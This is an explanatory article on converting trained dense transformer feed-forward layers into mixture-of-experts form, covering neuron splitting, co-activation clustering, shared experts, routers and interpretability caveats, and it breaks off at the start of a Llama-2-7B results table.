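# Converting trained dense networks into modular form after training

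## What conversion starts from and what it should produce

A dense neural network uses all its weights on every input, and nothing in its layout shows which part does which job. Converting it into modular form turns the trained network into one with many smaller parts, only a few of which run on any given input. This reduces the computation needed for each input and might make the network easier to understand. Most of the methods come from research on reducing computation, so separate evidence is needed that they also make networks easier to understand.

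### Building the parts in, or looking for them afterwards

People who want a network with understandable parts can train it in parts from the start, or train an ordinary dense network and analyse it afterwards. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls these two strategies intrinsic design and post-hoc analysis.

Analysis can be applied to models people already use, but many of its tools study a stand-in for the model. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes for an input) as a mix of a few features, ideally ones that people can name. It reproduces the activations only approximately, so an explanation built on its features may describe the autoencoder better than the model. Researchers can also intervene on the model directly, by switching off a component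 and watching what changes. This method is more trustworthy, but Gao, Meng and colleagues point out that it yields many small local findings that are hard to assemble into an account of the whole model.

Training in parts removes the need for a stand-in but reduces capability. In the clearest recent example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then cut each model down to the smallest set of components that could still do a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those they found in dense models of similar overall ability. But they call such models extremely inefficient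 to train and deploy, and think they are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the best models. They also had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

Researchers are therefore interested in a route between the two strategies. The dense model's training has already been paid for, and the model has the abilities people care about. If its computation could be moved into a form with visible parts, nobody would have to choose between a capable model and a readable one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one of two ways forward, alongside developing better methods for training interpretable models directly.

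Most conversion methods target the feed-forward layers, but the same idea also works on attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training a finished model further under a penalty that thins out its attention connections, with a constraint on the model's loss so that the thinning does not ruin its predictions.

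### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. The vector passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which lets a token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector.

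The feed-forward layer expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, typically four times as wide, and then projects it back. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that a sum is a useful way to write this:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) vᵢ

Here x is the token's vector and i runs over the hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron has a vector wᵢ that it reads with and a vector vᵢ that it writes with. The product wᵢ·x measures how well the input matches what the neuron reads for. The function σ turns that match into an activation. In the simplest case σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The neuron then adds vᵢ to the output, scaled by its activation. (The formula leaves out the bias terms, which are constants.)

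Many newer models use a variant named SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two reading vectors and multiplies their results:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ·x) Swish(wᵢ·x) vᵢ

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The layer is still a sum over neurons, but a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive and is seldom exactly zero. Inactivity is therefore a matter of degree, which complicates any method that skips inactive neurons.

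Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. With vectors of width d and a hidden layer of width 4d, a feed-forward layer's two weight matrices contain 8d² weights, compared with 4d² for attention. This makes feed-forward layers the obvious target for saving computation.

They are also easier to interpret than their size suggests. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. One neuron responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and another to descriptions of television shows. The study only covered each neuron's strongest activations, so it doesn't show what the neurons do the rest of the time.

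The order of the terms in the sum doesn't matter, so the neurons can be sorted into groups without changing what the layer computes. Many of the terms are also often zero, a property called activation sparsity. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that in T5-Large, a 700-million-parameter model that uses ReLU, fewer than 5% of the neurons were active for 90% of inputs. Most of a dense layer's computation therefore goes into terms that turn out to be zero.

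### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer puts several small networks, the experts, where a transformer would otherwise have one feed-forward layer. Each expert usually has the same form as a feed-forward layer. A router, itself a small network, gives every expert a score for the current token, and only the few with the highest scores run. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the output as

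y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight that the router assigns to it. For every expert the router does not pick, gᵢ is zero, and the computer can skip that expert altogether. The share of experts that run varies a good deal between models. It is a quarter in Mixtral-8x7B and about 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

If we sort a dense layer's neurons into groups and let Eᵢ(x) be the part of the sum that belongs to group i, the dense layer is the same function as a mixture of experts with every gᵢ set to 1. Setting some of the gᵢ to zero saves computation and introduces an error equal to the sum of the skipped groups' outputs.

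Many large language models are mixtures of experts from the start of training, so they need no conversion to become modular. A mixture of experts switches whole blocks of weights on and off, but almost all the weights inside a running expert are nonzero, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues count these models as weight-dense. Their own models are weight-sparse, meaning each neuron has only a few connections, which is a much stronger restriction.

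### Why a dense layer may be hard to read

Reading a network one neuron at a time works best if each neuron is monosemantic, meaning it responds to a single concept. But many neurons look polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no apparent connection. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using very small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When they were mostly absent, it stored extra ones in directions that were not at right angles. Each feature then looks slightly like some of the others, but this interference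 does little harm if they rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues cautioned that it was unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

If superposition is the problem, a modular network plausibly has an advantage, because concepts in separate experts, or on neurons with few connections, are less likely to overlap.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire challenged that account in an essay, arguing that most of the apparent mixing comes from poor tools and poor descriptions. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, one of his examples is a well-known neuron in an image model that fires for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. He now reads it as a detector of pointed shapes. In 2023 he interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. With modern AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of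 500 have one main meaning. In the essay, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, he puts the figure at roughly 90% for the newer Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. He also reports that dense models and mixtures of experts look roughly similar.

thezvi notes that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that a partial reading of a neuron could miss some of what it does in combination with others. But a study from a year earlier supports the essay. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the original neurons of several language models with sparse autoencoder features on eight measures, and the two scored in a similar range. If dense layers are already fairly readable, conversion has less to fix,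 and a converted model should have to beat the original neurons to count as more interpretable.

### Three routes

Conversion methods fall into three families. Splitting divides a layer's existing neurons among experts. Sparse upcycling copies the whole layer several times, adds a router and trains further. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or internal activations of the old one. Here the student is sparse or modular, and it may replace a single layer or the entire model.

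| Route | Where the new structure comes from | Do the original weights survive? | Does the weight count grow? | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Groups of the layer's own neurons | Yes, in a new order, unless further training follows | No, apart from a small router | Little: Zhang and colleagues trained each layer's router in minutes on one GPU |
| Sparse upcycling | Differences that develop between copies during further training | As a starting point, which training then changes | Yes, roughly in proportion to the number of copies | A further round of training for the model |
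| Distillation into a sparse or modular student | Constraints on the student | Not in the part that the student replaces | It depends on the student, which is often wider than the original | The most: the student learns its weights from the beginning |

The routes also differ in how much they assume about the dense model. Splitting can only expose existing groups of neurons, so if the dense model does not divide its computation among separate groups, the experts will be arbitrary. Upcycling does not need such groups, because the experts start as identical copies and any specialisation is new. A student model is the least constrained by the original's structure, so it can be the most cleanly modular, but it can also diverge the most from what its teacher computes.

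### Fast, readable and faithful

Zhang and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed to run a model. In their main results, the converted models used 10% to 30% of the feed-forward weights on each input and kept over 95% of the original performance. With 25% of the weights in use, the models ran twice as fast on a CPU and 1.2 times as fast on a GPU. These results show that a router can predict fairly well which neurons an input needs, but they would be just as good if nobody could identify what any of the experts does.

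Ordinary mixtures of experts have the same history. Their designers usually tune the routing to spread work evenly across experts, which has no particular connection to meaning. So a speed or accuracy result is not evidence of interpretability. Sparsity alone is not evidence either, because a unit that is rarely active can still respond to several unrelated things.

Apart from speed, the remaining questions are whether people can understand the parts and whether the converted model matches the original. A conversion can easily do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if someone assigns a layer's neurons to experts at random and runs every expert on every token, the converted model matches the original exactly, but the split doesn't help anyone understand it.

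The opposite failure is harder to spot because the result looks like success. Ye and colleagues also examined transcoders, which are wide layers with few active units, trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. Most of the transcoder features had no close counterpart among the original layer's neurons. Superposition could explain part of this, since a concept spread over many neurons would match none of them individually. But the transcoder may also have learned features that the original layer lacks. Interpretability scores don't show which explanation is right. On one test, which measures how well a few of a layer's units predict properties such as sentiment, the transcoder for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.85, the model's own neurons scored 0.83, and an untrained, randomly initialised network scored 0.80. A replication of OpenAI's weight-sparse work raises a similar concern in its title, *Weight sparse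 circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

A converted model can be faithful to the original in its outputs alone, giving nearly the same next-token probabilities, or also in the internal steps that produce them. Matching outputs is enough if the goal is a model that takes less compute to run, but learning how the dense model works requires matching the internal steps too. Otherwise the converted model can reach the same predictions by a different calculation, and even a clear explanation of it would be wrong about the original.

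## Splitting a layer's neurons into experts

Splitting leaves the neurons' weights unchanged, so the only decision is which neuron goes in which expert. *DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of ways to divide d neurons into E groups of s as d!/(s!)ᴱ. For a layer of 4,096 neurons and groups of 32, that number has more than 8,000 digits, so nobody can find the best grouping by trying them all.

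### Reordering leaves the output unchanged

Zhang and colleagues used matrices to show that the order of a layer's neurons doesn't affect its output. The neurons' reading vectors are the columns of a matrix W₁, and their writing vectors are the rows of a matrix W₂. Without bias terms, the layer computes σ(xW₁)W₂.

A permutation matrix P is a grid of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying by P shuffles the neurons, and multiplying by its transpose Pᵀ shuffles them back. The product PPᵀ therefore does nothing, and we can insert it anywhere:

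σ(xW₁)W₂ = σ(xW₁) P Pᵀ W₂ = σ(xW₁P) (PᵀW₂)

The second step works because σ acts on each number separately, so shuffling the numbers before applying σ gives the same result as shuffling them afterward. The right-hand side is the original layer with its neurons in a new order.

We make experts by choosing P so that the neurons in each group are adjacent, then cutting both matrices at the group boundaries. Each pair of blocks is a small feed-forward network, and the outputs of these networks add up to the original output. Each neuron's bias moves with the neuron, but the layer's output bias must be added only once, not once per expert.

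The argument also applies to SwiGLU layers. In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "neuron slice" for a neuron's two reading vectors and its writing vector. The slices are independent, so reordering them doesn't change the layer's output as long as the three vectors in each slice stay together.

The identity requires every neuron to belong to exactly one group. *LLaMA-MoE* (2024), a conversion of Llama-2-7B, also describes constructions in which experts share neurons. Running all the experts in those constructions would count a shared neuron more than once, unless something corrected for it.

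Any partition passes this test, even an arbitrary one, because the grouping matters only when some experts don't run. *Dense to MoE Adaptation for Compact Vision Language Action Policies* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, describes cutting the layer into consecutive slices of neurons in the order they are stored. If the neurons don't divide evenly, the first few experts get one extra neuron each.

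### A four-neuron example

Suppose a layer has four neurons and a single output, with output weights 1, 1, −1 and 2. Input A produces the activations (3, 0, 2, 0), so the output is 3·1 + 2·(−1) = 1. Input B produces (0, 4, 0, 1), so the output is 4·1 + 1·2 = 6. We want to split the neurons into two experts of two neurons each and run only one expert per input. There are three ways to pair the neurons.

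| Groups | Expert outputs on A (correct total: 1) | Smallest error on A | Expert outputs on B (correct total: 6) | Smallest error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 6 | 0 |
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 3 and −2 | 2 | 4 and 2 | 2 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | 3 and −2 | 2 | 2 and 4 | 2 |

In every row the two expert outputs add up to the correct total, as the identity guarantees. When only one expert runs, only the first grouping works. With groups {1,2} and {3,4}, the experts output 3 and −2 on input A. Neither is close to the correct total of 1, so even a perfect router could not fix this.

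The first grouping works because neurons 1 and 3 fire on the same input, as do neurons 2 and 4. Each input therefore needs only one group, because the other contributes nothing. Most splitting methods try to group neurons that fire together, and they differ mainly in how they measure this.

### The two splits in MoEfication

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced splitting, made all the experts the same size because equal blocks are easier to compute in parallel. They tried two ways of choosing which neurons to put in each expert.

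One method uses only the weights. Two neurons with similar reading vectors should fire on similar inputs, so Zhang and colleagues grouped neurons by running balanced k-means on their reading vectors. Ordinary k-means picks k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The balanced version also requires every cluster to have the same number of vectors, so some neurons are assigned to a centre that isn't their nearest.

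Clustering neurons by their weights with k-means requires no data, but similarity of weights is only a proxy for firing together. Two neurons can respond to quite different features that occur in the same inputs, and k-means on the weights would miss this connection.

The other way measures firing directly. Zhang and colleagues ran the model on training examples and computed, for each pair of neurons n and m,

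co-activation(n, m) = Σₓ hₙ(x) hₘ(x), counting only inputs x where both hₙ(x) and hₘ(x) are positive.

Here hₙ(x) is the value of neuron n before the ReLU. An input adds to the total only if both neurons fire, and it adds more if they fire strongly. In the four-neuron example, the pair (1,3) scores 3 × 2 = 6, the pair (2,4) scores 4 × 1 = 4, and the other four pairs score zero.

These scores define a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge between each pair weighted by its co-activation. The task is to cut the graph into equal parts so that as little weight as possible lies on edges between parts. In the example, the grouping {1,3} and {2,4} cuts nothing, while {1,2} and {3,4} cuts both edges, a total weight of 10. For real layers, Zhang and colleagues used a graph-partitioning algorithm that Karypis and Kumar published in 1998. It has three phases:

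1. Merge strongly connected neurons into "super neurons", which gives a much smaller graph.
2. Divide the small graph in two, then swap super neurons between the halves whenever a swap reduces the crossing edges. Repeat the halving until there are enough parts. Getting to 128 experts takes seven rounds.
3. Expand the super neurons back into ordinary ones and keep swapping individual neurons to tidy up the boundaries.

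The graphs could be split into experts while cutting few edges. In a T5-Large model fine-tuned on SST-2, a sentiment classification task, fewer than 0.1% of the edges crossed between experts in every layer of the decoder, the half of the model that generates the answer. A random split into 128 groups would cut about 99% of them. The decoder's share may be so low partly because the decoder only has to produce a one-word verdict on this task, which leaves little room for different firing patterns. The shares were higher in the encoder, which processes the input sentence, but still small.

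Zhang and colleagues chose 32 neurons per expert after pilot experiments. Smaller experts follow the firing patterns more closely and include fewer neurons that are unnecessary for a given input, but there are more of them to score for each token. At 32 neurons per expert, the T5 models had between 64 and 512 experts per layer. Expert sizes in later work vary widely. Bamba and colleagues used 128 neurons, which gives 86 experts per layer in Llama-2-7B, while the main configuration of Pei and colleagues, whose method is described next, has only eight experts of 1,376 neurons.

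As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues included what they called a random split. They set P to the identity matrix, which cut the layer in its stored order, much as the robotics conversion does. This is a fair baseline because training doesn't tend to place related neurons next to each other. With a trained router and a fifth of the neurons running, the two deliberate splits scored within half a point of each other on three tasks, and the random split scored one to four points lower. Zhang and colleagues judged the co-activation graph the better of the two deliberate methods overall, but their scores here are nearly equal.

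### Neurons that fire on almost everything

Both splits have trouble with a neuron that is active on nearly every input. In the co-activation graph, this neuron has heavy edges to much of the layer. It can join only one group, so a lot of edge weight crosses between groups whichever one it joins.

If we add neurons 5 and 6 to the four-neuron example, each with output weight 1 and an activation of 5 on both inputs, the correct outputs rise to 11 and 16. If we give one new neuron to each expert, making {1,3,5} and {2,4,6}, then running only one expert always loses a contribution of 5. We have to run both to get the right answer, so the split saves no computation. If we instead put neurons 5 and 6 in a third expert that always runs, each input again needs only one of the original groups.

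The same thing happens on a larger scale. If a layer of 4,096 neurons is split into 128 experts, one always-active neuron in each expert, or about 3% of the layer, is enough to make every expert necessary for every token. Skipping any expert then loses something important, so the router can avoid that loss only by selecting all of them.

*Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step method built around this problem. The method is called analytical because it computes the groups from activation statistics, without training. It is also designed for SwiGLU models, whose activations are rarely exactly zero, so it needs a new definition of when a neuron "fires".

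1. **Profile the neurons.** Run the dense model on eight texts of 2,048 tokens each, taken from Wikipedia articles. For each of the 16,384 tokens, mark the ten neurons in the layer with the largest activations, ignoring sign. Every neuron now has a list of 16,384 zeros and ones.
2. **Rank them.** A neuron's activation rate is the share of tokens on which it has a mark.
3. **Form the shared expert.** Take the neurons with the highest rates and put them in an expert that runs on every token. In the main configuration, this takes three-eighths of the layer.
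4. **Cluster the rest.** Divide the remaining neurons into five routed experts by balanced k-means on their lists of zeros and ones. The distance between two neurons depends on the number of tokens where one has a mark and the other doesn't.

In step 4, Pei and colleagues used the most active of the remaining neurons as the starting centres of the routed experts. To keep the experts equal in size, they gave each one a fixed number of places and filled them with a standard assignment algorithm that minimised the total distance between neurons and their centres. They then moved each centre to the average of its members and repeated the process. Building the experts for Llama-2-7B took four and a half minutes.

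The resulting layer sums the outputs of the shared expert and the routed experts that run, each with a weight of 1. In the main configuration, three of the five routed experts run on each token, so three-quarters of the layer's neurons are active.

Activation rates provide the evidence that the two kinds of neuron exist. When Pei and colleagues marked the top 1,000 neurons for each token in Llama-2-7B, most neurons were marked for around 7% of tokens, while a smaller set were marked for close to 100%. The choice of text seems to have little effect on which neurons are selected as shared. Selections made separately on mathematics, science and code overlapped by 80% to 86%, whereas two random selections of three-eighths of a layer would overlap by about 38%.

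But only a small part of the shared expert can be nearly always active in this sense. The method has no threshold and fills the available places from the top of the ranking. In Llama-2-7B, the shared expert takes 4,128 of the 11,008 neurons in each layer. With 1,000 marks per token, at most 2,000 neurons can have a mark on half the tokens or more. With ten marks per token, the setting Pei and colleagues used to build the experts, at most 20 can. The other few thousand neurons in the shared expert are only active more often than average.

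Ten marks per token also gives the clustering little data. Each neuron averages about 15 marks over the whole calibration set, and the most active neurons receive a disproportionate share. Any neurons with no marks have identical lists, so the algorithm has no basis for separating them.

*LLaMA-MoE v2* (2024) had already built a shared expert before this method, using the neurons that an importance measure rated as important to most experts. In Zhang and colleagues' converted T5-Small, the router picked some experts on more than 80% of inputs, so the co-activation split had apparently grouped some of the constantly active neurons together, though it wasn't designed to. When Pei and colleagues replaced other groupings with theirs and kept the router type fixed, scores on the knowledge test MMLU rose by 5 to 7 points. The swap changed the clustering as well as adding a shared expert, so the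 gain can't be credited to the shared expert alone.

Pei and colleagues give the shared expert the same share of neurons in every layer, but Zhao and colleagues found reasons to vary it. They recorded each neuron's average activation on a range of language tasks and divided the standard deviation across tasks by the mean. A low value means that the neuron is about equally active on every task. Most neurons in the first and last layers had low values, while the middle layers contained many specialised neurons.

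Zhao and colleagues therefore set the shared expert's size separately for each layer. If r is the fraction of a layer's neurons that count as specialised, the shared expert gets a fraction 0.7 − 0.5r of the layer's neurons. It gets 70% of them in a layer with no specialised neurons and 45% in a layer where half are specialised.

This supports the split between general and specialised neurons, but it measures something different from what Pei and colleagues measured. A neuron that fires on one token in ten in every task looks general when we compare task averages, but it is inactive on 90% of tokens, and a good router could skip it on those.

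### Grouping by contribution to the output

All of these measures are based on what goes into a neuron or how active it is, not on the vector it adds to the layer's output. Bamba and colleagues regard this as the main flaw of earlier methods, because the error from skipping an expert depends on what its neurons would have added.

Two neurons can fire strongly together and still have no combined effect on the layer's output. Suppose neuron 3 in the four-neuron example had an output weight of −1.5 instead of −1. On input A, neurons 1 and 3 would then contribute 3 and −3, which cancel, so we could skip both without changing the output. Their co-activation score would still be 6.

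Pei and colleagues argue for using activations alone because a neuron whose activation is close to zero also makes a contribution close to zero, whatever its output weights. This is a good reason to skip the least active neurons, but it doesn't help much in ranking the moderately active ones, and it doesn't account for contributions that cancel each other.

One remedy is to keep the same procedure but measure the neurons differently. *Inherit4Rec* (2026), on recommendation systems, scores each neuron by the average squared size of its contribution to the layer's output. The highest-scoring neurons form the shared expert, and the rest are grouped by whether their contributions tend to occur together.

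Bamba and colleagues learned the grouping by gradient descent. They keep a table with an adjustable score for each neuron-expert pair. At each training step, an algorithm rescales the table's rows and columns to produce fractional assignments, with each neuron's fractions adding up to 1 and each expert's adding up to 128. A rounding step then assigns each neuron to one expert, starting with the largest fractions and skipping experts that are full. The model runs with only the selected experts, and training adjusts the scores and the router together to bring its predictions closer to the dense model's. The original weights stay frozen. For Llama-3-8B, this took under three hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with minutes for the analytical approach.

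Bamba and colleagues also compared groupings on the last layer of Llama-2-7B, with 128 neurons per expert and ten experts active. The mean squared error was 10.62 for the random partition from *LLaMA-MoE*, 2.92 for the importance-based one from *LLaMA-MoE v2*, 0.61 for the method of Pei and colleagues, and 0.29 for their own. The test covers one layer, and the errors reflect the routers as well as the groups. Even so, the gap in error between random and activity-based grouping is much larger than the gap between activity-based and learned grouping.

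The learned groups are not very stable. Broveak, Kubicka and Tambe (2026), in *Spectral-MoE*, reimplemented the method with an added shared expert and tracked how often neurons changed groups in Llama-2-7B. Over the last 500 of 3,500 training steps, about 9% of the routed neurons moved to a different expert at every step. The figure fell to 0.33% only at the very end, when the learning rate was reaching zero and the scores could hardly change. Training therefore seems to have stopped at one of many groupings that work about equally well, so any particular group may not be a natural unit of the network.

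## Choosing which experts to run, and the error this causes

Once a layer's neurons are in groups, a router has to choose which groups to run for each token. The error from skipping the others is the sum of their outputs, which Pei and colleagues write as

F_MoE(x) − F(x) = −Σ Eᵢ(x), summing over the skipped experts.

Here F(x) is the original layer's output and F_MoE(x) is the split layer's. In the four-neuron example, running only expert {1,2} on input A gave 3 instead of 1, because the skipped expert would have added −2.

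The formula covers one layer with a given input. In a whole model, an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so later layers would give a different result even if all their experts ran.

The formula also assumes that every running expert has a router weight gᵢ of 1. Any other weight adds an error of (gᵢ − 1)Eᵢ(x) for that expert. When Pei and colleagues fine-tune a converted model, they use a weight of 1 + sᵢuᵢ, where sᵢ is the router's normalised score and uᵢ is a trainable number that starts at zero. Every running expert therefore has a weight of 1 when training starts.

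The ideal router would pick the experts that make the skipped outputs add up to the smallest vector. But finding them would require computing every expert's output, which is the work routing is meant to avoid, and then comparing a huge number of combinations. T5-Large has 128 experts per layer, and there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 26 of them. Practical routers score each expert separately and run the highest scorers. This misses cases where the outputs of two skipped experts would have cancelled each other out.

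### Predicting which neurons will fire

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of scoring experts in T5-Large, which uses ReLU. As a reference point, they computed all of a layer's activations, added up the positive ones in each expert, and ran the experts with the largest totals. This isn't usable in practice because it needs the activations that the router is supposed to avoid computing, but it shows roughly how well the model would do if a router predicted the activations perfectly.

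An alternative that takes less compute is to average the reading vectors of an expert's neurons and measure how closely the token's vector points in the direction of that average. But averaging loses information. If an expert has two neurons whose matches with the input are 5 and −5, the average match is 0, even though the first neuron would output 5 after ReLU.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small two-layer network for each feed-forward layer to predict every expert's total positive activation. They trained it on about 500,000 token vectors from the task's training data. In T5-Large, this router adds less than 2% to the layer's multiplications. As a crude baseline, they represented each expert by the reading vector of one of its neurons, chosen at random.

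The table shows accuracy when a fifth of the neurons run and the experts are built from the co-activation graph. SST-2 tests sentiment classification, MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and RACE tests reading comprehension.

| Selection method | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| True activations (reference) | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
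| Small trained network | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Similarity to average weights | 92.2 | 81.4 | 71.0 |
| One random neuron | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

The reference selection nearly matches the original model, so skipping four-fifths of the neurons does little harm if the right ones run. The trained network scores 0.9 to 1.8 points below the reference, and most of the loss relative to the original model comes from the network's wrong predictions about which experts to run.

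Grouping neurons that activate together makes it easier to predict which experts to run. When Zhang and colleagues instead split the layer in its stored order and selected experts by their true activations, the model still scored 80.0 on RACE, less than a point below the co-activation groups. When the trained network selected the experts, the score fell to 75.0. On all three tasks, the gap between these two selection methods was at least twice as large for the stored-order split as for the co-activation groups.

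Larger T5 models were easier to convert because their activations were sparser. In the 3-billion-parameter T5-XLarge, 80% of inputs activated fewer than 3% of the neurons. In the 60-million-parameter T5-Small, 40% of inputs activated more than 3%. T5-XLarge kept nearly 98% of its performance on SST-2 and MNLI with a tenth of its neurons running, while T5-Small needed 30% to 40% of its neurons to do the same. Across models of different sizes and tasks of different difficulty, the converted models kept over 95% of their performance with 10% to 30% of the feed-forward weights.

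Zhang and colleagues obtained these results in 2021 under favourable conditions. They fine-tuned each model on a single task and trained its routers on data from that task. A general-purpose language model needs a router that works on any text, and most newer models don't use ReLU.

### Activations that never quite reach zero

In a ReLU model, if every neuron in an expert is at zero, the expert outputs zero, so skipping it causes no error.

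GELU, the activation function in BERT and GPT models, and Swish, the one in SwiGLU layers, both output small negative values when the match is negative. For a match of −1, GELU gives about −0.16 and Swish about −0.27. A SwiGLU layer then multiplies the Swish output by a second match, which may be large. Nearly every expert therefore contributes something on every token, so skipping one introduces error.

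Small contributions can also add up. Suppose a layer skips 4,000 neurons, each of which would have added a vector of length 0.01. The total error has a length of about 0.63 if the vectors point in random directions and 40 if they all point the same way.

One solution is to switch the model's activation function to ReLU. Zhang and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in BERT-Large and continued pretraining for 400 steps, about 4% as many as the original pretraining took. The new model scored within half a point of the original on SST-2 and MNLI. After splitting, it kept 97% of its performance while using 30% to 40% of its neurons. *ReM* (2025), which proposes another conversion method, describes this kind of replacement as resource-intensive.

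Another approach is to make the dense model's activations sparser before splitting it. Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, did this with a training penalty, which they found made conversion significantly more efficient. They also let the number of running experts vary from token to token, because some inputs activate many more neurons than others. The drawback is that the computation per token becomes unpredictable, as Bamba and colleagues point out about a similar method.

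G-MoEfication, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends MoEfication to models without ReLU. Instead of treating a skipped expert's output as zero, it keeps representative values for that expert. If mᵢ is the fixed vector that stands in for expert i, the error becomes

Σ (mᵢ − Eᵢ(x)), summing over the skipped experts.

If an expert adds roughly the same small vector on every token where the router skips it, mᵢ cancels most of the error with almost no extra computation, but it can't correct for the part of the output that changes from token to token. Pei and colleagues reran both methods on Llama-2-7B with three-quarters of the feed-forward neurons running. G-MoEfication scored 36.4% on MMLU and MoEfication scored 35.2%, where random guessing scores 25%. In this setting, at least, replacing zeros with representative values recovered little of the lost accuracy.

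### A router built from one neuron per expert

Pei and colleagues build their own router without training it. They reuse the neurons' lists of zeros and ones from the clustering step. For each expert j, they choose a representative neuron Rⱼ, the one whose list is closest to the average list of the group:

Rⱼ = the neuron n in expert j with the smallest ‖cₙ − ĉⱼ‖

Here cₙ is neuron n's list and ĉⱼ is the average for expert j. The representative's activation on the current token then serves as the expert's score:

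sⱼ(x) = (u_Rⱼ·x) Swish(w_Rⱼ·x)

The vectors u and w are the representative's two reading vectors, copied from the dense model. The router therefore computes only one neuron per routed expert, or five in the main configuration.

In using this score, Pei and colleagues assume, as in their grouping, that a small activation means a small contribution, so the router should skip the experts whose activations have the smallest total absolute value. They also assume that one neuron's activation is a good guide to this total. In Llama-2-7B, that neuron has to represent 1,376 neurons. Zhang and colleagues' random-neuron baseline shows that this kind of shortcut can work badly even with 32 neurons per expert, although a carefully chosen neuron should do better than a random one.

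Another problem with the published formula is that it ranks experts by the signed activation of their representatives, not the magnitude. A representative at −4 is strongly active, but its expert ranks below one whose representative is at 0. The router can therefore skip an expert that would have made a large contribution.

Even so, the analytical router did better than the alternatives in Pei and colleagues' tests. Keeping MoEfication's groups but replacing its trained router with the analytical one raised the MMLU score from 35.2% to 37.3%. The same replacement raised G-MoEfication's score from 36.4% to 39.2%. In T5, however, the trained router was clearly the best usable option. It may have done worse in Pei and colleagues' tests because Zhang and colleagues designed it to predict positive ReLU activations, which are a poor guide to what matters in a SwiGLU layer.

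Zhao and colleagues also avoid training, but they average the gate vectors (the w vectors) of all the neurons in an expert and multiply the average by the token's vector. This is close to the similarity method from T5. With a quarter of Llama-3-8B's feed-forward neurons skipped, their conversion averaged 60.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for Pei and colleagues' method and 72.8 for the dense model. They also used different calibration data and varied the size of the shared expert between layers, so the router may not be responsible for the gain.

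Another experiment in the same paper selected SwiGLU neurons individually instead of in groups, keeping the half with the largest gate activations for each token. Llama-3-8B averaged 68.2 on the same five benchmarks. Skipping half of the neurons individually lowered that average by 4.6 points, while skipping a quarter of them in groups lowered it by 12.4. Much of the converted model's loss therefore comes from having to choose whole groups and from choosing the wrong ones. Individual selection is impractical, however, because it requires computing every gate activation first and then fetching weights scattered across memory.

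### Results on Llama-2-7B

Pei and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to compare their method with the random split from *LLaMA-MoE*, the importance-based split from *LLaMA-MoE v2*, and EMoE (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023), which clusters neurons by their reading vectors. Every converted model skips a quarter of its feed-forward neurons. The scores are percentages on five multiple-choice benchmarks that test common sense and basic science.

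| Model | PIQA | WinoGrande | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Llama-2-7B | 78.8 | 69.1 | 74.6 | 46.2 | 76.0 | 68.9 |
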